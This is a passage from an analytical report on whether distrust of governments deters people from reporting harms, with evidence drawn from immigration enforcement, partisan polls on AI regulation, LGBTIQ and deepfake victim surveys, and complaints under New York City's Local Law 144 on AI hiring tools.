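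This is the closest of the natural experiments to complaint-led enforcement of AI rules. Workers stopped complaining to OSHA because of Secure Communities, a programme that another part of the government ran and that did not change OSHA's job.

An earlier draft by Grittner and Johnson (2020) also shows how complaints can send inspectors to the wrong places. On average, OSHA received more complaints from more dangerous workplaces, but the relationship reversed at workplaces with larger shares of Hispanic workers. If migrants who apply for jobs are similarly reluctant to complain, a data protection office that investigates after twelve complaints in a month may spend its time on the companies whose applicants feel safest complaining, and seldom look at the software that scores cleaners and farm workers.

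Barab (2025), in *Immigration enforcement undermines worker health and safety*, concludes from the study that workers need more unions. This is consistent with the American survey in which unionised workers complained to the government far more often. A union can complain without naming the worker, though it can't change what immigration officers do.

### Fear or disapproval

People can avoid an authority because they fear it or because they object to it. In the reporting rule, fear is the risk of losing something by coming forward (r × L), whereas disapproval either lowers the expected chance of help (p) or adds an aversion to dealing with the authority at all (A). Fear should keep people who have something to lose from reporting, and should ease when the danger does, whereas disapproval should also deter people who are in no danger.

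Secure Communities seems to have reduced crime reporting mostly through fear rather than disapproval. Many non-Hispanic Americans presumably objected to the programme, yet their reporting did not change. Gonçalves and colleagues leave disapproval out of their model, in which a victim reports a crime if the benefit exceeds the hassle plus the expected harm from deportation, given how likely the victim believes deportation to be. In a 2012 survey they cite, 70% of unauthorised immigrants, 44% of all Latinos and 28% of US-born Latinos said they were less likely to contact the police because officers might ask about their own immigration status or that of people they knew. US citizens need not fear being deported themselves, but many have relatives or neighbours who do.

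The researchers' wording has shifted in the same direction. The abstract of the January 2024 draft ended by stressing the importance of "trust in institutions". The 2026 abstract refers to "deportation fears" and does not mention trust.

The opposite change came in 2015, when the government replaced Secure Communities with a narrower programme that concentrated on people convicted of serious crimes. Immigrants could now report crimes more safely, while committing a serious crime was no safer than before. *The effect of immigration enforcement on crime reporting* (Jácome, 2022) compared Hispanic and non-Hispanic complainants in the same Dallas neighbourhoods. Serious crimes reported to the police by Hispanic people rose by about 4%, or around 1,200 extra reports in a year and a half. The Hispanic share of suspects and arrests stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the extra reports did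 not come from more crime by Hispanic offenders.

The 4% rise was much smaller than the 30% fall, but most Hispanic residents were not at risk. About 20–25% of Dallas County's Hispanic population were unauthorised immigrants. If only they changed their behaviour, and they had been making reports in proportion to their numbers, their reports must have risen by about 16–20%. The new programme also lasted only until January 2017, and people may take longer to believe that a danger has passed than that it has arrived.

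Fear of an authority is still hard to separate completely from distrust of its values, because how much people fear it depends partly on what they think it wants. A Hispanic woman in Dallas had to guess whether an officer who took her burglary report would pass on her name, and she would surely have guessed differently about an officer she thought was on her side. But a regulator cannot always reduce this fear by improving its own reputation. Gonçalves and colleagues note that local police who tried to guarantee protection to immigrants often could not, because federal immigration agents had their own authority. A promise of confidentiality from an AI regulator would help a frightened migrant only if it also bound the immigration authorities.

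The fall in calls after George Floyd's murder looks more like disapproval than fear, at least in white neighbourhoods. White Americans are much less likely than Black Americans to suffer police violence, yet their calls per gunshot fell just as much and their opinions of the police also worsened. This is not strong evidence that people withdraw from an authority whose values they reject, because gunfire also rose, which exaggerates the fall in willingness to call in white neighbourhoods as it does elsewhere. In Milwaukee, where most of the lost calls were from Black neighbourhoods, either fear or disapproval could explain the result.

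### When the president belongs to the other party

Studies of party loyalty come closer than studies of the police or immigration to isolating the effect of perceived values, because fear is unlikely to explain why people behave differently when the party in charge changes. A conservative who dislikes a Democratic president, for example, runs no special risk by buying health insurance or filing an honest tax return.

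Lerman, Sadin and Trachtman (2017), in *Policy Uptake as Political Behavior*, studied the Affordable Care Act (Obamacare), which set up online exchanges where people without insurance could buy it. All else being equal, Republicans used the exchanges less than Democrats did. In a later article, Public Health Post's *ACA*, Trachtman reports from surveys in 2014 and 2016 that Republicans were 12% less likely than Democrats to buy insurance on the exchanges, 7% more likely to buy it directly from an insurer, and 6% more likely to go without.

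That comparison leaves many possible explanations, so the researchers ran a large field experiment. They encouraged some people to enrol through the government's website and others through a private one, which played down the state's role. In the private-website group, the enrolment gap between Republicans and Democrats closed. Both groups were enrolling under the same law, so Republicans seem to have wanted the insurance but disliked getting it from the government.

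The dislike might not be about values alone. Lerman and colleagues write that a Republican might stay away because they oppose a larger state on principle, expect other Republicans to disapprove, or think the government is bad at running things. The last reason is about competence, and it is common. In a 2015 survey, Republicans were 32 percentage points more likely than Democrats to say that the federal government runs its programmes poorly. A private website would appeal to people with any of these reasons.

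People who object to a program because of the politicians behind it may still use it when they need it. Bursztyn, Kolstad and colleagues (2024), in *Polarization and Public Policy*, describe Luis Lang, a lifelong Republican in South Carolina who publicly refused to buy insurance under the Affordable Care Act. When he later needed treatment to save his sight, he tried to enrol but had missed the deadline. The researchers found that healthier Republicans accounted for the party difference in enrolment, while sicker Republicans, who had more to gain, enrolled much as other people did. There was no such pattern for other kinds of insurance, which counts against the idea that healthy Republicans are more relaxed about risk. Similarly, people who drank orange juice reacted less than other people to which president's EPA had defended antibiotic spraying.

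Insurance under the Act is also more like a remedy than a complaint, because the government offers something of value and the person decides whether to take it. A regulator that people distrust might have more success if a company, an ombudsman or a charity made the offer. Who makes the offer would probably matter more to Ruth, who could easily turn down £200, than to somebody who needs a sexual deepfake removed.

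Cullen, Turner and Washington (2021), in *Political Alignment, Attitudes toward Government, and Tax Evasion*, used elections in which the presidency changed parties to study signs of tax evasion. After such an election, strongly partisan counties that had opposed the old president supported the new one, and vice versa. When the president's party matched the county's, taxpayers reported more of the kinds of income that are easy to hide and made fewer suspect claims for the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-paid workers. Tax officials also had cause to audit fewer returns, and fewer audits found that the taxpayer owed more.

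People in these counties also viewed taxes and public spending more favourably when their party held the presidency. The American Economic Association introduced its podcast on the findings with two of the researchers, *The politics of tax evasion* (2021), by describing hiding income as a form of political protest for some Americans.

Taxpayers evaded less under a president from their own party, and an instrumental explanation does not explain this well. If they expected that president to go easy on them, cheating would have been safer and they should have evaded more. Changes in how well people were treated also seem an unlikely cause, since the same tax agency collected the money before and after each election. A county might have grown richer under a friendly president, which would raise reported income, but it is harder to see why prosperity would also reduce suspect claims and failed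 audits.

The study compares counties, so it can't show which residents changed their behaviour. It also measures obedience, which may not predict whether people complain about AI harms. Someone could stop cheating on her taxes out of goodwill towards a president and still see no point in writing to a regulator about a job rejection.

Researchers could, however, apply this design to complaints about AI products. A change of president alters whose side many people think the FTC is on, so researchers could compare how complaints change in Republican and Democratic counties. They would also need a count of harms that does not depend on complaints, as the microphones provided for gunfire. For hiring software, repeated tests with matched CVs might provide this count. For sexual deepfakes, researchers could count the images on a fixed set of websites, though they would miss images shared privately.

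## Opinion polls on who can be trusted to regulate AI

Both before and after the presidency last changed hands, pollsters asked Americans how much they trust their government to regulate AI, so the results show whether that trust changes with the party in power. The polls are mainly evidence about how perceived values affect trust, and hardly at all about what people do after AI harms them.

### How the two parties changed places

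The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American polling organisation, asked people how much confidence they had in the US government to regulate the use of AI effectively, and in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. It asked in 2024, when Joe Biden was president, and again in February 2026, a year into Donald Trump's second term. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop et al., 2026) gives the share of people with little or no confidence, counting independents who lean towards a party as supporters of that party.

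| Little or no confidence in | Year | Everyone | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

In 2024 Republicans were 16 points more likely than Democrats to doubt the government. In 2026 Democrats were 13 points more likely than Republicans to doubt it, a swing of 29 points. The 2026 survey covered 5,119 adults, so the margin of error for each party is probably two or three points, far too small to explain the swing.

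The overall figure rose by only five points. Similarly, a Fox News poll in January 2026 found that 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, about the same as in 2023. The value similarity account predicts opposite movements that nearly cancel out.

Some of the swing may come from people who changed party. If voters who trusted Trump's government joined the Republicans because they liked him, the Republican figure would have improved even if nobody had changed their opinion of the government.

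### Whether values explain the swing

Confidence in companies also shifted by party, although no president runs them. Republicans were one point more likely than Democrats to doubt the companies in 2024, but Democrats were 12 points more likely to doubt them in 2026, a swing of 13 points. This may be because Republicans' opinion of AI improved while Democrats' worsened. Subtracting that swing from the 29-point swing in doubts about the government leaves 16 points that concern the government alone. Nearly all of these come from Democrats, whose doubts rose by 20 points for the government and 6 for companies. Republicans' doubts fell by 9 points for the government and 7 for companies, so a better opinion of AI in general could account for most of the Republican change.

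The subtraction may remove too much, though. People might lose confidence in companies because they think the government no longer keeps them in check. The 13 points would then partly be an effect of distrust in the government.

Trust in the federal government as a whole moved in the same way. According to *Public trust in U.S. government falls near record low, Pew finds* (2025), 26% of Republicans trusted it most of the time, up from 11% under Biden, while trust among Democrats fell to 9%, their lowest figure on record. E&E News' *Only 1 in 3 Americans trust the government, survey finds* reports another survey, in which Republican trust rose from 10% to 42% in a year. The Partnership for Public Service's *Trust in government remains low, with significant partisan shifts* notes that supporters of the president's party have consistently trusted the government more since the 1960s. Pew's AI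 question may therefore mostly measure how people feel about the president. If so, an AI regulator would gain or lose trust at each election regardless of what it did. Hawkins's interviewees similarly tied their trust in a regulator to the wider political system.

Policy also changed with the president. Inside Telecom's *Nobody Trusts Anyone to Regulate AI, Research Finds* lists voluntary safety commitments and an AI Bill of Rights among the Biden administration's measures. Trump has also backed voluntary safeguards and company self-policing, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence*, and wrote in September 2026 that a "strong and smart" president was the only guardrail AI needed. A Democrat who wanted strict rules could have lost confidence because of the government's actions, regardless of which party was in power.

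That explanation works less well for Republicans. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, a survey that began on the same day as Pew's, 53% of Republicans said that the government had done too little to regulate AI. If they had judged the government by its rules alone, a lighter approach would have been unlikely to reduce their doubts.

The word "effectively" in Pew's question suggests competence, but people may also take it to cover whether the government is willing to act. A Democrat could then lose confidence because she thought the government had stopped trying, had lost capable staff, or both, and her answer wouldn't show which.

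Worry about AI does not explain why Democrats and Republicans differed in 2025 in how much they trusted the US to regulate it. A survey that March found an 18-point gap in trust between the parties, but Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in June. Worry and party have since become harder to separate. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in September 2026. Democrats may have become more worried and so harder to reassure, but distrust may also cause some of the worry, because people who think that nobody is in control may worry more.

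The swing is strong evidence that people's trust in the government to regulate AI depends on who is in power, but only weak evidence that perceived values about AI are the cause. A better test would be to ask people what they want from AI policy and what they think the government wants.

*Trump and AI* reports an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September 2026, but doesn't name the pollster. People chose safety or innovation as their own top priority for AI, and then chose the one they thought President Trump put first.

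| | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put safety first themselves | 80% | 77% | 73% |
| Put innovation first themselves | 10% | 10% | 18% |
| Think Trump puts safety first | 3% | 9% | 28% |
| Think Trump puts innovation first | 63% | 60% | 42% |
| Could at most think that he shares their priority | 13% | 19% | 46% |
| Approve of his AI policy | 4% | 15% | 40% |

The row on shared priorities is calculated from the rows above it. At most 28% of Republicans can both put safety first and think that Trump does, and at most 18% can both put innovation first and think that he does, so at most 46% can think he shares their priority. The true shares are probably lower. Voters in all three groups had similar priorities but disagreed about Trump's, and approval was higher in groups where more voters could have thought he shared theirs.

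Value similarity predicts that result, but so does loyalty to Trump. The survey first asked whether people approved of him as president, and supporters who had just said yes may well have assumed that he shared their priorities. Loyalty is a harder explanation to apply to a larger Reuters/Ipsos poll, which the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported in *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026). The poll found that 57% of registered voters, including a third of Republicans, thought his administration was not taking the risks of AI seriously enough.

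### Trusting somebody else's regulator

In March 2025, Pew asked 3,605 Americans whether they trusted the US, the European Union and China to regulate AI effectively. Among Democrats, 54% trusted the EU and 36% trusted the US. Among Republicans, 54% trusted the US and about a third trusted the EU. Majorities of both parties distrusted China.

Democrats and Republicans ranked the same two governments in opposite orders, so real differences in competence can't explain their disagreement. They may have heard different things about the EU, or mean different things by effective regulation. Somebody who fears that rules will hold back American companies could call a strict regulator ineffective, and somebody who fears the companies could say the same of a lenient one. In either case, people's values would affect how they judge competence.

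In Pew's survey of 25 countries, as summarized by IT-Online, people on the ideological right trusted the US more as an AI regulator than other people did. Europeans who support right-wing populist parties also trusted the US more, and they trusted the EU less. These Europeans can't vote in American elections and get nothing from American agencies, so ordinary party loyalty explains little of their trust in the US. A better explanation is that they feel the American government shares their outlook, although admiration for Trump himself could produce the same poll results.

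Other countries have party gaps like the American one. Pew Research Center found that in most of the 25 countries, supporters of the governing party were more likely than others to trust their country to regulate AI. In 19 countries, people who were more excited than concerned about AI were also more likely to trust their country to regulate it, by 35 points in Greece. A government that promotes AI may appeal to people who like the technology, whichever party they vote for.

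Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* found that, across the same countries, a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI, 37% the US and 27% China. Trust in a foreign regulator is of little use to most people who have been harmed by AI. For example, if an American employer's software rejects the CV of a Democrat in Ohio, she would normally have to complain to an American agency, even if she would rather deal with the EU.

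### British doubts about motives

British pollsters have asked more directly about motives. In late 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute surveyed 1,928 adults about AI regulation. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025), an article in which a director at the institute argues for stricter rules, reports that 84% were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs before the public's when it regulates AI. This is Ruth's suspicion of the ICO applied to the whole government. But people can worry that something might happen without thinking that it does, and a question that names only one danger tends to attract agreement, so the 84% is better read as the share who find the suspicion plausible.

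In the same survey, 89% said it was important that AI be regulated independently, and 1% said it was not at all important. The 89% may have meant independence from ministers, from technology companies or from both. The ICO is already formally independent of ministers, but that will not reassure people who want independence from industry.

Parker also writes that older people, people without higher education and people with little digital confidence were the most likely to expect AI to harm them and felt the least able to shape how it is governed. If they are right about the harm, those with the most to report will often be people who doubt they can influence regulation.

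In the Ada Lovelace Institute's earlier survey, half of respondents did not feel that decisions about AI represented their views and values. The survey included extra people from ethnic minorities and from low-income and digitally excluded households. Police use of facial recognition concerned 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people, compared with 39% of the general population. People on lower incomes saw less benefit than people on higher incomes in every use of AI in the survey. These gaps are in attitudes to the technology rather than to the regulator. Someone who dislikes facial recognition because she distrusts the police might still trust the ICO to deal with a complaint about it.

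In that survey, 72% of people said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years before, and 88% thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of a seriously harmful product. Procedures for appealing against an AI's decision would make 65% more comfortable. This result is the most relevant to a complaints system, but people can find an appeals procedure comforting without ever using it.

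### Trust across richer countries

In 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) asked people in its member countries how likely their government was to regulate new technologies appropriately, so that businesses and citizens could use them responsibly. According to the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), 42% thought it likely, about the same as in 2023. The share ranged from 60% in Switzerland and 56% in Finland to 30% in Ireland and 26% in Latvia. Because the question combines businesses and citizens, people who think the government helps only businesses have no clear way to say so.

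The OECD also asked what people expected when government agencies use AI themselves. While 43% expected services better suited to individual needs and 42% expected lower costs, only 35% expected fair and unbiased treatment and 32% expected agencies to protect their personal information. Among those who feared they might face discrimination, 40% expected none of the six benefits in the survey, compared with 35% of everyone. The gap by education was wider, with 42% of people with less schooling expecting none of the benefits, compared with 28% of the highly educated.

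In the OECD's analysis, people who expected good regulation were confident about 0.75 more of the six benefits, on average, than otherwise similar people. The analysis also accounted for trust in the national government and the civil service, and no other opinion of government made as large a difference. But people gave all these answers in one sitting, and general goodwill would explain some of the difference. Although trusting people were more optimistic about government AI, countries with higher trust were not reliably more optimistic, so a regulator in a country such as Norway can't assume that general trust will extend to AI.

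### The American polls of autumn 2026

Many Americans trust neither major party to handle AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late-September survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. When asked which party they trusted more to handle AI, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither.

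Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that only about half of each party's supporters thought their party was better on AI. They spoke to Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who objects to Trump's approach but doubts that the Democrats would do better. She told them that politicians in Washington are "weak on doing anything for anyone but themselves". Her complaint is about politicians' motives, so a change of president would not resolve it.

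Polls also differ on which party has the advantage on AI. In mid-September, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic advantage. The Annenberg survey had earlier asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better than Trump on eight issues. Democrats and Republicans were 65 points apart on AI regulation, the smallest gap of the eight. The swing that Pew found could therefore grow if AI becomes a typical partisan issue.

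People who distrust both parties may prefer a regulator outside politics. Navigator Research, a progressive pollster, let people pick up to three bodies they trusted to regulate AI (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Independent experts came first with 48%, followed by a new federal agency with 33%. AI companies and an international organisation each got 21%, and 17% trusted none of the bodies listed. Independent experts are easy to trust in a poll because they have no record of enforcement yet. If they could fine companies or dismiss complaints, they would be a government agency, and some of the 48% would presumably start to distrust them too.

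### Wanting rules and using them

Many Americans want the government to do more about AI even though they distrust it. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin (2026) surveyed 2,980 people in October for *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* and found that 76% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, including 68% of Republicans. On data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, 78% said it was doing too little, while 59% did not trust the national government to act in society's best interest. Since these shares add up to 137%, at least 37% of people must have held both opinions.

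In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed a mid-2023 survey of 1,099 American adults and concluded that people who trust government more want more regulation. Their statistical model controlled for trust in AI companies and AI products, age, income and politics. A rise of one standard deviation in trust in government was associated with a rise of 0.23 standard deviations in support for slowing AI down, and of 0.20 in support for banning some advanced AI.

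Without those adjustments, the relationship disappears or reverses. People who said they trusted governments were less keen to slow AI down, with a correlation of −0.28, because people who trust one institution usually trust others too. In the version of the model that uses this single question, trust in government has a direct link of only 0.09 to support for a slowdown. But it has a correlation of 0.68 with trust in AI companies, which lowers support by 0.21, and of 0.62 with trust in AI products, which lowers support by 0.38. Multiplying each correlation by its effect and adding the direct link gives 0.09 − 0.14 − 0.24 = −0.29, almost exactly the correlation in the raw answers.

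The larger figures, 0.23 and 0.20, come from an index that adds two questions about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. Bullock and colleagues describe it as a measure of competence and warn against applying it to trust in government more broadly. Their study therefore shows little about trust in motives, and it measured opinions about slowing or banning AI, not behaviour.

People can also want rules without using them. Answering a pollster takes no effort and exposes nobody, so the effort (C) and the expected loss from exposure (r × L) in the reporting rule are both zero. The benefit goes to the whole country, and the person answering can imagine a better regulator than the one she has. Ruth could tell a pollster that she wants a powerful, independent regulator for hiring software and still not write to the ICO about her own rejection, for the same reasons as before.

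People who distrust companies want the government to control them, but in the UK a data complaint goes to the company first. Parker reports that 51% of the British public do not trust large technology companies to act in the public interest. Someone who feels this way about the company that harmed her may strongly want regulation but be very reluctant to begin a complaint.

The effect of Pew's swing on complaints therefore depends on how differently doubters behave. People's behaviour sometimes follows the party in power, as it did with insurance and taxes. Suppose, using invented rates, that people who doubt the government report 5% of the AI harms they suffer and everyone else reports 10%. Among 1,000 harmed Democrats, Pew's shares would imply 73 reports in 2024 and 63 in 2026. Among 1,000 harmed Republicans, reports would rise from 65 to about 70. The regulator would see total reports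 fall from 138 to about 133 and could easily mistake this for an ordinary dip. If doubters instead reported 9% of harms, reports from Democrats would drop only from 95 to 93, so even a 20-point fall in their confidence would barely affect the complaint records.

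## Victim surveys and complaint records

Unlike opinion polls, which ask the whole public about regulators, victim surveys ask people who have suffered a harm what they did about it. Some also ask those who did not report it why. Distrust of the authorities is a common reason, but people also give several others, some of which have little to do with a government's values.

### Why victims say they kept quiet

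In 2023 the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) surveyed 100,577 lesbian, gay, bisexual, trans, intersex and queer (LGBTIQ) people in 30 European countries. According to FRA's *LGBTIQ equality at a crossroads* (2024), only 11% of those who had felt discrimination in the past year said that anyone had reported the latest incident, about the same as in 2019. Of those reports, 8% went to the police and 4% to an equality body, the public office that deals with discrimination, while a third went to somebody at the place where the incident happened and 14% to the employer. On those figures, equality bodies heard about roughly four in every 1,000 of the latest incidents.

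FRA asked the victims who had not reported for their reasons, and let them give several. It asked similar questions of people who had suffered a physical or sexual attack (18% reported it) or harassment (8% reported it) because they were LGBTIQ. A dash in the table means FRA gives no figure.

| Reason for not reporting | Discrimination | Attack | Harassment | Mainly a matter of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
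| Nothing would happen or change | 49% | 44% | 36% | Futility |
| Not worth reporting, or not serious enough | 37% | 35% | 53% | Effort |
| Would not be taken seriously | 33% | – | – | Distrust of motives |
| Did not trust the authorities or the police | 31% | 34% | 21% | Distrust |
| Feared a homophobic or transphobic reaction from the police | – | 33% | 16% | Fear and distrust of motives |
| Did not want to reveal being LGBTIQ, or felt ashamed | 26% | 20% | – | Fear |
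| Did not know how or where to report | 21% | – | – | Ignorance |

Victims of discrimination could also answer that they had felt too hurt or stressed to act, had dealt with the problem themselves or with family and friends, or had feared intimidation by the perpetrator. FRA, which also surveys ethnic minorities, writes that people gave similar reasons for not reporting discrimination in its other surveys.

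The last column of the table sorts the answers only roughly, because people can give the same answer for different reasons. "Nothing would change" implies a low chance of useful action (p), and Ruth's p combines the regulator's willingness with its competence. People would tick that box whether they thought their equality body had no powers or no interest in them. Fear of a prejudiced reaction from the police, which a third of the victims who did not report attacks gave as a reason, most clearly concerns an authority's values. But people may expect more hostility from a police officer than from a caseworker at a data protection office, so that share may not carry over to AI regulators.

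Some of the pessimism is well founded. Among victims who went to the police, 69% were dissatisfied with how officers handled an attack and 65% with how they handled harassment.

Fear of exposure shows up in reporting rates as well as in the reasons people gave. Of the respondents who were very open about being LGBTIQ, 16% had reported the most recent discrimination they experienced, compared with 7% of those who were never open about it, for whom a complaint would have meant telling somebody new. The victim of a sexual deepfake is similarly exposed if she has to show the image to a stranger to have it removed, however much she trusts the stranger's employer.

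### How much silence distrust explains

The 31% of non-reporting victims who distrusted the authorities may not all have stayed silent because of that distrust. Of every 100 victims of discrimination, 89 did not report it, and about 28 of those 89 distrusted the authorities. If all 28 had reported, the reporting rate would have risen from 11% to 39%.

The real effect of distrust on reporting must be smaller than 31%, since many people gave more than one reason for not reporting. Someone who distrusts the authorities and also thinks the incident too trivial to report would probably not report it even under a government she admired. A worse problem is that FRA put the question only to people who had not reported. If 31% of the people who did report also distrusted the authorities, distrust made no difference to who reported. To find out whether it did, FRA would have to ask both groups the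 same question.

FRA asked all respondents whether their government effectively combats prejudice and intolerance against LGBTIQ people. The question comes fairly close to measuring perceived values, although "effectively" brings in competence, as it does in Pew's question about AI. The share who said yes fell from 30% in 2019 to 25% in 2023, while reporting of discrimination hardly changed. The drops were large in countries where the share had been high, such as Ireland, Sweden and the Netherlands.

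The flat reporting rate is weak evidence against an effect of values, because opinion changed by only five points. Even if people who think well of their government reported 20% of incidents and everyone else reported 8% (hypothetical rates), that change would lower the overall rate only from 11.6% to 11.0%.

Differences between countries are much larger, and they don't line up well with opinions of the government. In Malta, 61% thought their government combats prejudice, and 20% of victims reported discrimination, the highest rate in the EU. In Hungary the figures were 3% and 6%. Those two countries fit the theory, but in both Italy and Poland only 4% thought well of the government's efforts, while 16% of victims reported in Italy, the second-highest rate, and 5% in Poland. Awareness of equality bodies doesn't explain that gap either, since 94% had heard of one in Poland, compared with 29%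 in Italy.

Opinion of the government matches the reporting of attacks even less well than the reporting of discrimination. Respondents in Luxembourg had the best opinion of their government, at 64%, but reported the smallest share of attacks, at 5%. The figures for Luxembourg and Malta are shaky because small countries contribute few victims. These are also the extremes that FRA picks out, and the countries in between might fit better. Still, the most natural explanation for the Italian figure is that most reports of discrimination go to someone outside the government, such as the victim's manager, so they need not depend on what the victim thinks of the government.

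### Victims of sexual deepfakes

Surveys of AI harm that ask about reporting mostly concern sexual images. The largest, *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025), covered 16,693 adults in ten countries and five kinds of abuse, from secret filming to threats. One kind was digitally altering someone's face or body to make a sexual image without permission, which 8% said had happened to them. Victims were asked about their most significant experience, so the reporting figures combine all five kinds. Among victims, 38.8% had gone to the police, an online safety agency, or a website or search engine. Another 14.3% had told only people such as friends or family, 30.9% had told nobody, and the rest preferred not to say.

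Among people who reported, the most common motive was to get the imagery taken down (36.3%), followed by punishment of the perpetrator (32.5%), while 20.1% wanted recognition of what they had been through. People who wrote in their own words about doing nothing mentioned shame, how long ago the incident happened, and the belief that they had no grounds to act because nobody had posted the image. Victims also rated every listed action, including reporting, as unhelpful more often than helpful. The researchers list shame, lack of awareness, and poor options for redress among the likely reasons for silence. A regulator could improve the options for redress even if people's opinions of its values stayed the same.

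British figures on how many victims go to the police vary widely. For *Examining public attitudes to deepfakes*, Desroches, Hull and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,700 people in England and Wales on behalf of the consultancy Crest Advisory. According to Jacob Paul's report for the radio station LBC, 7% of them had appeared in a sexual or intimate deepfake, and 51% of those had told the police. But according to *Police warn of rising threat from sexual deepfakes*, a release from the National Police Chiefs' Council, only 4% of people who reported intimate image abuse to the Revenge Porn Helpline, a British support service, had also reported it to the police.

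Neither figure is a good estimate of the national reporting rate. The 51% comes from about 119 people (7% of 1,700), so its margin of error is about nine points either way. Careless answers can also distort surveys of rare experiences. If 2% of the whole sample had ticked the box by mistake, they would make up more than a quarter of the supposed victims. The helpline's callers are real victims, but some may have chosen a helpline because they did not want to involve the police or mainly wanted the image removed.

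Reporting rates also vary in surveys of online abuse in general. In *Hearing the Victims Voice* (2022), a British survey, 62% had reported to the police or to internet companies, and 65% of those who went to the companies were dissatisfied. Newswav's *Online violence and deepfakes push women out of work, survey finds* describes another survey, in which 25% had reported online violence to the police. Differences in what counts as a report, the kind of abuse and how researchers find victims probably explain much of the spread between 4% and 62%. Comparing two of these surveys to see whether trust affects reporting would mostly measure those differences.

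There is some evidence for the rival reasons, that reporting takes too much effort or seems futile. *An AI-Based Approach to Early Reporting and Justice Initiation* (2026) describes a study in which volunteers tried to report the sharing of intimate images. They ran into obstacles, and having to describe the abuse on a blank page made them anxious, although they were only pretending to be victims. Jones's *Intimate Image Abuse Research Reveals Rising Reports but Low Charge Rates*, a study for the domestic abuse charity Refuge, found that reports of such abuse are rising in the UK while few cases lead to a charge.

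Science & Technology in Policing's *New Research Highlights Public Attitudes Towards Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes* reports that only 14% of people in the Crest survey knew the current law, though this figure is for the general public, and victims may look up the law once they need it. Most people agreed that sexual deepfakes are harmful, but many considered crimes such as phone theft more damaging, which may also discourage victims from reporting.

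This kind of survey would not work for Ruth, who knows only that a company turned her down. Most of the evidence on hiring software therefore comes from complaint records.

### Two complaints in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law anywhere to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). It covers software that screens people for jobs or promotion. The city passed it in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, according to the department's *AEDT FAQ*.

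DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that an employer must hire an independent auditor every year to test its AI hiring tool, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that it will use the tool. The audit looks for disparate impact, which is discrimination by a rule or tool that looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group, and which doesn't require proof of intent. The auditor compares how often the tool selects each sex and each racial or ethnic group. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. The department can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day.

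None of the three duties concerns the result of the audit, so an applicant who complains under this law is complaining about a missing audit, summary or notice. To complain, she needs to know that the employer used a tool the law covers, which she would have learned from the notice. An employer that breaks the law by sending no notice therefore leaves the applicants most likely to complain without the information they need to do so.

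The law covers a hiring tool only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human's judgement. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) quotes the journalist Hilke Schellmann as saying that companies avoid the law by claiming some human involvement, and that rejected applicants "are none the wiser".

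New York City had received no complaints under Local Law 144 by September 2024. It had received two by the end of June 2025, after two years of enforcement, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The New York State Comptroller published an audit in December 2025 that helps explain the low number.

The Comptroller's staff posed as complainants and made 12 test calls to 311, the city's information and complaints line. Three calls reached the right department. Operators sent eight callers to the state labour department and told one to complain to the employer. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the online instructions did not explain how to complain about hiring tools, and that the system did not log most of the test calls as such complaints.

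The Comptroller's staff also checked the department's own search for violations. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one problem. The staff looked at the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and public posting. That count may understate the problem because all 32 companies had published an audit, so the review left out any company that ignored the law entirely.

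### Why the silence is not evidence of distrust

Poor call routing alone cannot explain why there were only two complaints in two years. If a quarter of callers got through, two complaints would mean about eight attempts. That share is a rough estimate from twelve test calls and could plausibly be as low as 5%, but even then there would have been only about 40 attempts. In a city with millions of workers, nearly everybody who might have had a case never tried to complain.

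Either ignorance of violations or distrust of the department could explain why it receives few complaints, and the complaint record is consistent with both. Suppose 80 applicants know that an employer has broken the law, but only 10% of them trust the department enough to call. Eight people call and two get through. If only eight applicants know, but all of them trust the department completely, eight people still call and two get through. The department receives two complaints in both cases, even though most of the informed applicants in the first case distrust it.

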